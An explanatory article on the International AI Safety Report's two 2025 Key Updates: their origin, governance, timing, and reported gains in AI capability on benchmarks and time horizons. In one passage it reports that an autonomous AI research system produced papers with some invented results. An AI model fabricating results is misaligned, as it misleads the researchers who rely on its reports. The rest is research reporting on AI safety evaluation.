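# The Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report

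## The report series and what a key update is

The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. He takes advice from experts nominated by some 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026. Between them, in October and November 2025, Bengio and his team published two much shorter reports, each called a "Key Update". The first covers AI capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covers technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk.

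### From Bletchley to the second edition

The series began with the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Countries at the summit agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, but would not produce new material or recommend policy. The UK commissioned Bengio as Chair and promised to provide a secretariat. The list attached to that statement names 29 countries and the EU, and New Zealand later joined as the 30th country. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report was inspired by the IPCC, the UN-backed panel that assesses climate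 change research.

In February 2024, the UK government set out a short set of principles and procedures in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The first report was to come in two iterations, one in the second quarter of 2024 and one in the fourth. The first iteration, the interim report, came out on schedule. The UK government's page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* gives its publication date as 17 May 2024, five days before its delivery at the AI summit in Seoul. The second iteration came about a month late and became the first full edition. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives its date as 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. By then the series had its present, shorter name.

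The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025 (PR Newswire, 2025) and the second on 25 November (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026 (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), the same month as India's AI Impact Summit.

| Document | Date of publication | Pages | References |
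|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 132 | 861 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | 298 | 1,366 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 32 | 168 |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 28 | 175 |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | 220 | 1,451 |

Each update is about a tenth as long as the 2025 edition and has about an eighth as many references. The page counts include covers and reference lists. In the second update, the highlights, introduction, main text and conclusion take up only 13 pages.

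The subject of the series has narrowed over time. The Bletchley statement referred to frontier AI, and the interim report covered general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. It left out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which each had a section in 2025.

### Who does what

Under the 2024 rules, the Chair decides the scope of a report, appoints the writers and settles the final wording. He is also ultimately responsible for the result, although a disclaimer in every document separates the text from his personal views.

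The writing group, mostly researchers at universities and independent institutes, drafts the text under lead writers. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers for both Key Updates and the 2026 edition. Daniel Privitera was lead writer for the 2025 edition, and Sören Mindermann was its scientific lead. The UK government agreed at the outset that the scientists would have complete independence, and the writers state in the full editions that they had full discretion over the content.

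Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the UN and the OECD, though the OECD was not on the panel for the interim report. The rules call for the panel to meet at least twice while each report is being developed, and members comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a page for such objections, headed "Differing views". Both updates carry a notice that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy. After publication, members are also responsible for sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel.

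The Chair appoints the Senior Advisers, who are leading researchers and represent no government. They include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Under the 2024 rules, their job is to give the writers direction, advice and support. In practice, they review drafts.

The Secretariat runs the process by convening the panel, collating its comments and coordinating the edits that follow. It also advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Its staff come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The UK has agreed to keep providing the Secretariat until the participating countries find it a long-term international host.

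### Terms

In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain how developers build a general-purpose AI model. The model is a neural network made of many layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. During pre-training, developers run a very large body of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then strengthens particular abilities. One method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model to generate responses to prompts. Training and inference both use computing power, or "compute". An AI system is a model together with the software through which people use it. If a developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight, and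 the developer can no longer recall it or control what others do with it.

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, which uses more compute at inference and helps with hard problems. In *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) use "reasoning" to describe an observable change in how models process information and do not mean to imply consciousness or human-like thought. An AI agent is a general-purpose AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with little or no human oversight. It might create files, act on the web or delegate work to other agents.

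Researchers measure AI systems with evaluations, which are systematic assessments of a system's performance, weaknesses or effects. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Because benchmark scores are hard to translate into practical usefulness, the Key Updates also cite the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the system itself may finish them in minutes.

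A technical safeguard is a measure against misuse or malfunction, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering out harmful outputs. All known safeguards can fail, so developers combine several, hoping that a later one will stop what an earlier one lets through. This is called defence-in-depth. A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a document setting out how a company plans to test and control its most capable models, and what it will do if they acquire dangerous capabilities.

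A document's evidence cutoff is the date after which its writers add no new research. For the 2025 edition this was 5 December 2024, when writing ended; the 2026 edition draws on evidence from before December 2025. Evidence age is the time between the cutoff of the newest document on a subject and the day someone reads that document. The 2025 edition's evidence was about eight weeks old on the day of publication and more than ten months old just before the first Key Update came out.

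### What counts as a Key Update

A Key Update is a short report published between two full editions. It covers selected subjects, reports what has changed since the last edition, and has the same Chair and series name as the full editions. Most of this follows from Bengio's foreword to the first Key Update, where he introduces "shorter, focused reports that highlight the most important developments between full editions" and explains that the field moves too quickly for full editions alone. The 2024 rules do not provide for this format. Under those rules, the Secretariat was asked only to explore options for reports after 2024.

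A key update revisits selected subjects from the full report and can add others. The 2025 edition has sections on 13 kinds of risk. The first update covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, the labour market and keeping AI systems under control, but leaves out most of the other risks. It also covers AI companions (applications that form ongoing personal relationships with their users), which had no section of their own in the 2025 edition.

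The shared Chair and name help settle whether some documents count as Key Updates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 synthesis by a large international group that the second update cites, is not a Key Update, although Bengio was its first author, it appeared between the two editions, and it dealt with a selected subject. It is outside the series and did not come from the process described above, with its panel and Secretariat. For the same reasons, the thematic briefs of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the United Nations says are issued alongside annual reports, are not Key Updates.

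The Key Updates differ from the report's summaries in that they present new evidence. They have their own reference lists and rest largely on research that came out too late for the 2025 edition. The 20-page Extended Summary for Policymakers condenses the 2026 edition and adds no evidence to it, though it is shorter than either Key Update and may well be more useful to a busy official. The executive summary of the 2025 edition, which the UK government also released in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, adds no evidence either.

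Corrections are another matter again. A correction repairs something that was wrong on the day of publication, whereas an update reports that the world has moved on. Bengio and colleagues chose risk areas for the first update where substantial new evidence called for a new assessment, and this implies no fault in the old one. The updates are also separate publications with their own numbers in the UK government's research series, and they leave the text of January 2025 as it was. The second update itself offers an example of what a correction would be for. Its text cites reference 150 for China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, but entry 150 in the list is SB-53, a Californian law on large AI developers. An erratum could fix this in one line. (The government's web page for the 2025 edition does carry a notice of withdrawal, which a hasty reader might take for a retraction. It records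 only that the report has moved to its own website.)

The interim report of May 2024 is easier to confuse with an update, partly because the British minister Michelle Donelan called it an "interim update" in her foreword, although there was no earlier edition to update. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) covers everything the mandate called for, from capabilities through risks to technical methods of reducing them, and at 132 pages it is more than four times as long as either Key Update. In his own foreword, Bengio called it a first attempt and promised to add evidence and viewpoints on the way to a final version. The UK government likewise announced a "first iteration", with a final report to come, in its press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The 2025 edition then replaced the interim report, whereas a Key Update supplements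 a finished edition, which remains the reference for every subject the update leaves out.

One text from before October 2025 comes close to meeting the definition. Between the end of writing on 5 December 2024 and publication in January, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, a reasoning model that did markedly better than its predecessors in programming, abstract reasoning and science. It was too late to include these results in the chapters, so Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, placed a two-page Chair's note with the word "update" in its title ahead of the key findings. He reported that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the report's risk assessments were written. The note is short and selective, reports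 a change and comes from the Chair, but it was published inside a full edition and updates that same edition. It is best understood as a forerunner, which shows that Key Updates were already needed when the first full edition appeared.

### Is the second update an early chapter?

The second update fits the definition less well than the first. It reviews a year of work on safeguards and risk management, and it appeared ten weeks before the 2026 edition, which has a 50-page chapter on risk management. One could argue that it is just part of that chapter, published early as an update.

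Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) evidently planned the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* together with the 2026 edition of the report and divided the work between the two. The update groups its material into technical methods and institutional approaches, and it covers risk management practices, technical safeguards and monitoring, and open-weight models, all of which have sections in the 2026 edition. The lead writers were the same, and the update's contributor page refers readers to the panel for the 2026 edition. The strongest evidence is the update's passage on defence-in-depth. A diagram shows four layers of protection, the last of which is societal resilience, meaning the ability of a society to resist, recover from or adapt to harm. The update covers the first three layers and refers readers to the then forthcoming 2026 edition for the fourth, which has its own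 section there.

The timing also supports this. The 2026 edition covers evidence from before December 2025, a cutoff only days after the second update came out. It could therefore add little that was newer, though it had room for much more detail. By contrast, the first update came out almost 16 weeks before the 2026 edition, and its subjects are spread over two chapters there.

A chapter of the full report has to describe the state of its subject, including what has stayed the same, because its readers may have nothing else to go on. The update is meant to document what has changed since the 2025 edition, and it mostly keeps to that. For example, it takes two sentences to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. It also notes the known weakness that human ratings can be inconsistent or mistaken. The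 rest of the passage covers refinements, such as ways of detecting misleading patterns in the ratings and tools that help raters find errors. The corresponding chapter of the 2025 edition runs to 57 pages and includes technical methods for protecting privacy, which the update omits.

The second update therefore meets the definition, which depends on what a document does for the previous edition and does not rule out reusing its material in the next one. It updated the 2025 edition and also served as groundwork for a chapter of the 2026 edition. The overlap does affect its value. The second update mainly gave readers the material sooner, by ten weeks at most, because a fuller account of the same subject was available from 3 February 2026. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, counts two Key Updates since the 2025 edition, so the format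 has only two examples to define it, and one of them only narrowly meets the definition.

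## Why updates were issued in autumn 2025

The two Key Updates came out within six weeks of each other, after almost nine months in which the series had published nothing new. Bengio's explanation is that AI moves too fast for a yearly report. That is a good reason to publish updates, but it doesn't explain their timing, because AI was also moving fast in 2024. An event in 2025 may have persuaded Bengio and his team to report early, or they may have chosen the dates in advance to suit the next full edition. Both could be true, but an update prompted by an event would probably differ from a scheduled one in its timing and subjects.

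### The stated reason

In the foreword to the first update, Bengio writes that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks. He made the same argument that day in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article he wrote with the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, for Transformer, an online publication about AI. They wrote that reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications when the report's first edition appeared. By October, millions of people used them daily, and the developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning.

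The three also raise a concern missing from the foreword. People soon take each new capability for granted, which makes it hard to judge accurately how fast AI is improving. An update can help even readers who follow AI news every day, because it compares the present with a fixed date, in this case January 2025.

Other sources repeat this reason but add little to it. The press release for the first update, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), gives it in one sentence, and the Chair's office repeated that sentence almost word for word in the November release that AAP carried. DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence) gives the same explanation in its news item *Second key update to the AI Safety Report*. The explanation probably comes from Bengio's team in every case, so these sources are not independent support.

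The UK government had already noted in its February 2024 rules that AI was "developing at pace", and gave this as the reason the report would cite some work that had not been peer reviewed. Updates were less necessary then because the first report was planned as two iterations within a year. The first full edition came out 257 days after the interim report. The second full edition followed 370 days later, but the first Key Update came out 259 days after the first full edition, almost the same interval as the year before. This may be a coincidence, but the updates made up for a slower cycle of full reports as well as for fast progress in AI.

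### Possible triggers

By January 2025, the o3 results in Bengio's Chair's note had already put the first edition out of date in one respect. Over the following months, reasoning models spread through the industry and brought large gains on tests of mathematics, science and coding. If this progress prompted the updates, it did so gradually, with no particular date as the trigger. An update in response to o3 itself would have made most sense in the spring.

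The line introducing the article in Transformer comes closest to naming a trigger, citing rapid developments that "necessitated an early update". An editor probably wrote that line, since it mentions the authors in the third person. The authors do not single out any event as the trigger.

Between May and August 2025, three companies released models with extra safeguards meant to stop people from using them to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic could not establish that its model had crossed the threshold for what the company calls AI Safety Level 3, but it also could not rule out that further testing would show this. It applied the level anyway, tightening internal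 security against theft of the model and restricting the model's use. OpenAI applied similar "High capability" safeguards because it could not rule out that its models would help novices create biological weapons, though it had no definitive evidence that they would.

Google DeepMind concluded that its model's technical knowledge of such weapons was enough to count as an early warning sign, and it restricted deployment as a result. This was a tentative positive finding, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not reach a finding. Bengio and colleagues do not make this distinction in the second update. They write that testing at all three companies could not rule out misuse for biological weapons.

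These releases would have been a good reason for an update. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Three leading developers had faced a similar dilemma with their own products and had acted before the evidence was conclusive. The timing also fits, since the first update came about ten weeks after GPT-5.

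The contents of the updates fit this explanation less well. The first update discusses the releases mainly in a highlight and a single paragraph, and its sections on the labour market and AI companions are unrelated to them. The releases matter more in the second update, where Bengio and colleagues write that work on risk management has "taken on new significance" now that advances in capabilities have prompted stronger measures, and use the three companies as their example. This helps explain why they chose safeguards as a subject, but it hardly explains the date, more than three months after the last of the releases.

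### Signs of a schedule

Work on the 2026 edition began almost as soon as the 2025 edition was out. In the later edition's list of contributors, Bengio and colleagues mention a "planning phase" from February to July 2025, with Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann as advisers to the Chair. From July, the two were consultants to the team. Both Key Updates list them in the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026", which probably means they led work on the 2026 edition until Clare and Prunkl took over. The planning therefore started before any of the three companies' releases, and both advisers later helped write the updates. But the planning was for a full edition, and the note about it doesn't mention updates.

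An earlier date may also have been impractical, because an update needs a panel to comment on it and the panel was still incomplete in the summer. On 4 July, the UK government's list of members showed Australia as awaiting a nomination. Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, later filled the seat, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

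The full editions, like the interim report before them, are timed to summits. About nine months passed between the Seoul and Paris summits, but a year passed between Paris and India, which left time for shorter updates. In an October press release on PR Newswire, Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the comprehensive report due before the Indian summit. In November, he again presented the updates as a resource for decision-makers ahead of that report.

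The choice of subjects also looks planned. The UK government describes the full 2025 report as a summary of the evidence on three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them. The October update addresses the first two questions and the November update the third, so together they cover all three. Bengio also called the October document the "first" Key Update and wrote of "Key Updates" in the plural, so he evidently expected to publish at least one more.

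### When the team decided on the format

There appears to be no public record of when Bengio decided to issue updates or who proposed them. In its 2024 rules, the UK government said it hoped a plan for later reports would be ready to announce before the first full edition came out. In January 2025 it announced a more limited plan, under which Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025 and talks at the UN, among AI safety institutes and elsewhere would inform the longer-term arrangements.

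The format had not appeared on the UK government's website by the summer either. In its notice on the panel and the rules, last revised on 4 July 2025, the government promises a "second publication" that will build on the first, and mentions nothing in between. The withdrawal notice on the page for the 2025 edition does mention "updates and future reports", but "updates" there could refer to any kind of news.

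The earliest announcement of the format seems to be the press release of 15 October, the day the first update came out. The decision must be older, because 16 people besides the lead writers worked on the text and the panel commented on it. Bengio and colleagues cite results from August 2025, but by the time of publication leading systems had already improved again on one of the coding tests in the text. The team was therefore still adding evidence in August or later, and finished some time before the middle of October. The decision could date from the planning phase, or from August if the team worked quickly.

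### What the dates suggest

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | First full edition | 257 |
| First full edition | First Key Update | 259 |
| First Key Update | Second Key Update | 41 |
| Second Key Update | Second full edition | 70 |

The timing of the updates is hard to explain by the pace of AI alone, which would have favoured fairly regular intervals. Two evenly spaced updates between the full editions would have appeared around 1 June and 2 October 2025. Nothing appeared for the first 70% of the period, and then both updates and the next full edition came out within 111 days. AI was already advancing before the autumn, as the releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind show. An update in June would also have done more to keep the evidence age down than one published ten weeks before a full edition.

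An update triggered by an event should cover the affected subject and appear soon after the event, with little regard to the date of the next full edition. The first update could have come about this way. The second is much less likely to have done so, because it appeared only 41 days after the first, which is very little time to draft a report, collect comments from a panel with members from 30 countries and revise the text. Nine of the 11 people in its writing group had also worked on the first update. The team was very probably preparing the second before the first came out, and Bengio and colleagues name no event between the two dates that called for it.

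The production schedule of the 2026 edition explains the intervals between publications better than the purpose Bengio gives in his foreword. On this account, the team finished planning the edition in July, published two updates, each covering part of the subject, and then delivered the full edition in time for the summit in India. The schedule would also explain the long gap in the first half of 2025, if little writing could begin before the planning was done.

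Events may still have influenced the decision to issue updates at all. Bengio's team could have decided on them after Anthropic's release in May or OpenAI's in August, then fitted two in before the next edition, and the intervals would look the same. Only a dated plan or minutes from 2025 could settle this, and neither seems to be public.

### How the team chose its subjects

Bengio writes in the foreword that the first update focuses on areas where "especially significant changes" have occurred since January 2025, but he and his colleagues do not define the phrase. Elsewhere, they describe the selected topics as risk areas with substantial new evidence, and note that policymakers have paid attention to several of them. Selecting for significant change can produce a different list than selecting for new evidence, because a risk can grow while the evidence about it stays thin, and many new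 studies can show that little has changed.

The labour market is an example. The first update has a section on it, although the main finding is that AI had made little difference to overall employment and wages. Since the change was small, the section was presumably included because there was new evidence. The update has no section on manipulation, even though Bengio and colleagues report in the introduction that AI systems in laboratory studies were getting better at influencing people's beliefs and decisions. The subject did not get a section until the 2026 edition. In the foreword, Bengio names biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems as the areas with new challenges, but the update also has sections on the labour market and AI companions, which he does not list.

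The simplest explanation is that the writers used their judgement about what to cover. The 2024 rules left the scope to the Chair and set no criteria for choosing it. The choice was easier for the second update because safeguards and risk management were the only parts of the full report's scheme left to cover.

Bengio and his team also do not seem to have published any threshold for issuing an update, such as a certain rise in the 50% time horizon, a serious incident, or a finding that contradicts the last full edition. The 2024 rules contain no such threshold. They call for a review of the rules before any further reports, but as of 4 July 2025, the change log of the UK government's notice records only a new list of panel members.

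Judgement may be a better basis than a fixed threshold for deciding when to issue an update, since benchmarks go out of date quickly and a threshold might miss the development that matters most. But Anthropic and OpenAI had set out in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards, so outsiders could compare their conduct with their promises. Outsiders cannot do this for the Key Updates, so when months pass without one, they cannot tell whether too little has happened to justify an update or the team is busy with the next full edition.

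## What the two updates reported

The main claim of the first update, by Bengio and colleagues, is that many of the biggest gains in AI in 2025 came from reinforcement learning after pre-training and from using more computing power when models answer. Developers had previously improved models largely by making them bigger, with more data and computing power in pre-training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and AI improved most on those tasks. The second update covers how well safeguards work outside the laboratory, which is much harder to measure.

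### Where the gains came from

Developers had used reinforcement learning for years to make models follow instructions and hold natural conversations. In the newer method, a model works on problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or code that must pass tests. Each correct answer earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to solve problems that way. Over many rounds, the model learns to break a problem into steps and work through them. The method needs no large new body of text, but it needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some newer systems pair a general-purpose model with a program that checks every step of a proof.

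More computing power at inference lets a model write a longer chain of steps or try several routes to a solution before it responds. The simplest version is to generate several answers and choose the most common one. If a model answered a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its attempts were independent, the majority answer from five attempts would be right 68% of the time. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the real improvement is usually smaller, but a developer can still gain some accuracy this way without changing the model.

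Bengio and colleagues credit the new techniques for recent gains more strongly in their summary of key points than in the main text. In the summary, they contrast the techniques with building larger models. In the main text, they write only that the gains came "in significant part" from the techniques. They add that pre-training still matters, and that the four models with the largest training runs yet all came out in 2025. They do not estimate how much each factor contributed, which would be hard to do because developers usually change several things between one model and the next.

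In their article for Transformer, Bengio and colleagues go further and write that the improvements came largely without larger training runs. To them, this suggests that there are more clever techniques left to discover, and that capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to level off. The argument has a gap, because a new technique can bring one large gain and then little more. But later results on the same kinds of test show that progress did continue in 2026.

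The updates' explanation for the gains was also still current a year later. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

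### What the tests showed

The table lists the main results. The figures for FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond come from the Transformer article and the rest from the update.

| Test | What it measures | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six contest problems that require proofs | No figure given | Five of six |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from over 100 fields | Under 5% (models from early 2024) | About 26% (August) |
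| FrontierMath | Maths problems that take experts hours or days | About 10% (start of 2025) | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level multiple-choice questions in science | About 75% (December 2024) | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real problems in existing software | About 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% |
| 50% time horizon | Length of task an AI system completes half the time | 18 minutes (a year earlier) | Over 2 hours |
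| Simulated customer service | Office tasks that experts mostly judged realistic | No figure given | Under 40% |

**Mathematics.** In July 2025, several general-purpose models reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of its six problems under competition-like conditions. Bengio and colleagues consider mathematical reasoning especially important to monitor because it also helps with other work, such as AI research and verifying safety-critical software. They caution that tests of this kind have clear answers and established methods, while mathematicians often work with incomplete information and several valid approaches.

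By November 2026, AI had moved from contest problems to some of the most famous open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a report of a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Lean is a language for computer-checked proofs, and the hypothesis is a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

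**Humanity's Last Exam** is a set of more than 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very difficult. It tests knowledge and reasoning, but only on questions with a fixed answer. In the update, Bengio and colleagues compare the best score of August 2025 with those of models released in early 2024, whereas in the article they compare it with a score of about 5% at the start of 2025. The fivefold rise is therefore less startling in the update, where it took 18 months, than in the article, where it took eight.

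An analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite it for the general point that evaluations have known shortcomings, but do not mention it beside the 26% figure. Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise, because they limit the score even a perfect model could get.

Scores did rise. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives 46.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 without tools. That model had been out since at least May 2026, so the figure may understate what the best systems could do by November. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. The Artificial Analysis index instead uses a 1,000-question version of the exam called HLE-Diamond.

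**Coding.** SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix small to medium-sized problems from real software projects. The best models solved almost none of them at the beginning of 2024. Some of the later improvement may come from memorizing the problems. Researchers found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the test's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests, which suggests that the models had seen the problems in training. On LiveCodeBench Pro, whose designers tried to rule this out, the top reasoning model without external tools solved 53% of medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones.

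By late 2026, evaluators were comparing coding models on newer and harder tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although it set a record of 170 in mathematics. These scores can't be converted into percentages on SWE-bench Verified, but they show that the leading models no longer rank in the same order in both skills.

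Bengio and colleagues also looked at whether AI's coding ability was useful in practice. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, used AI tools daily, but 47% somewhat or highly mistrusted them. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers benefited most. In a smaller controlled study, 16 experienced developers working on large codebases they knew well took 19% longer with AI tools. Writing the code themselves may have been quicker than explaining the job to an assistant.

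### The 50% time horizon

The time horizon is the figure that has changed most since the update, and it depends more than the others on how researchers calculate it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. It describes the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, skilled professionals attempt the work and METR averages their successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. A curve of this kind has the form

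chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, the horizon h was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and can be scored by a program, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model could take over two hours of an employee's ordinary work.

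In the update, the horizon rises from 18 minutes to over two hours in about a year, and in the article it rises from 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. With GPT-5 as the end point, both imply a doubling time of about four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, though with signs of acceleration from 2024. Bengio and colleagues do not state a doubling time in the update, but their figures fit the faster pace.

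That pace has held. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results on a larger set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports both rapid progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times for the new set are estimates.

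Fithian (2026) has since examined the method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropping the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer ones. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. On a logarithmic scale, only about a quarter of the rise reported in the update falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so most of it probably reflects progress on harder tasks.

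In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in human task times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend in the first update is therefore more reliable than its time horizon of "over 2 hours".

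### Realistic work and research

Bengio and colleagues reported much weaker results on tasks that resemble an ordinary job. In customer service simulations, which domain experts judged realistic in 90% of cases, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. In a simulation of a small software firm, the best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks, which included gathering information and writing emails. The best model succeeded 12% of the time on open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip or making a purchase. They suggest this is partly because AI systems could not learn from working relationships or build up knowledge of an organisation as a colleague does.

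The models of late 2026 were far more capable, but the gap remained. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a critic of short forecasts, and the comparison depends on how he matched models and tasks. But according to Faisal, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

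Models also remained unreliable on simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models short prompts that most people would find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. The update reports a similar weakness in 2025, when leading models did much worse than people at recognising different views of the same object.

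Bengio and colleagues describe AI as complementing scientists rather than replacing them. An analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts found stylistic signs of AI use in at least 13.5% of those published in 2024, and in up to 40% in some disciplines. Scientists also used AI to review literature, write laboratory protocols and help design experiments. However, one group evaluated an autonomous research system and found that the system's papers had shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and some invented results. Research ideas from AI systems also scored lower on quality than human ideas that led to published papers.

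METR's November 2026 results cover one kind of research, designing new evaluations. Its staff found none of the models' evaluations good enough to use. Yet Faisal reports that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models seem to be improving at work that needs judgement, but more slowly than at work that a program can check.

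Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the models of 2025 were really reasoning. Some researchers had found that reasoning models failed on problems above a certain level of complexity, even with enough computing power, and that rewording questions could lower scores by as much as 65%. Models also sometimes reached correct answers through faulty logic. These findings suggest pattern-matching, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model mainly needs to know how often it will fail on unfamiliar problems. The update can't say how often that will happen in general, partly because most evaluations were in English and used tidy questions.

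### The risks in the first update

The first update gives fewer firm numbers on risks than on capabilities, because it is easier to score a model on a set of questions than to find out what people do with it. Bengio and colleagues often report one strong test result and then give several reasons why it may not hold outside the test.

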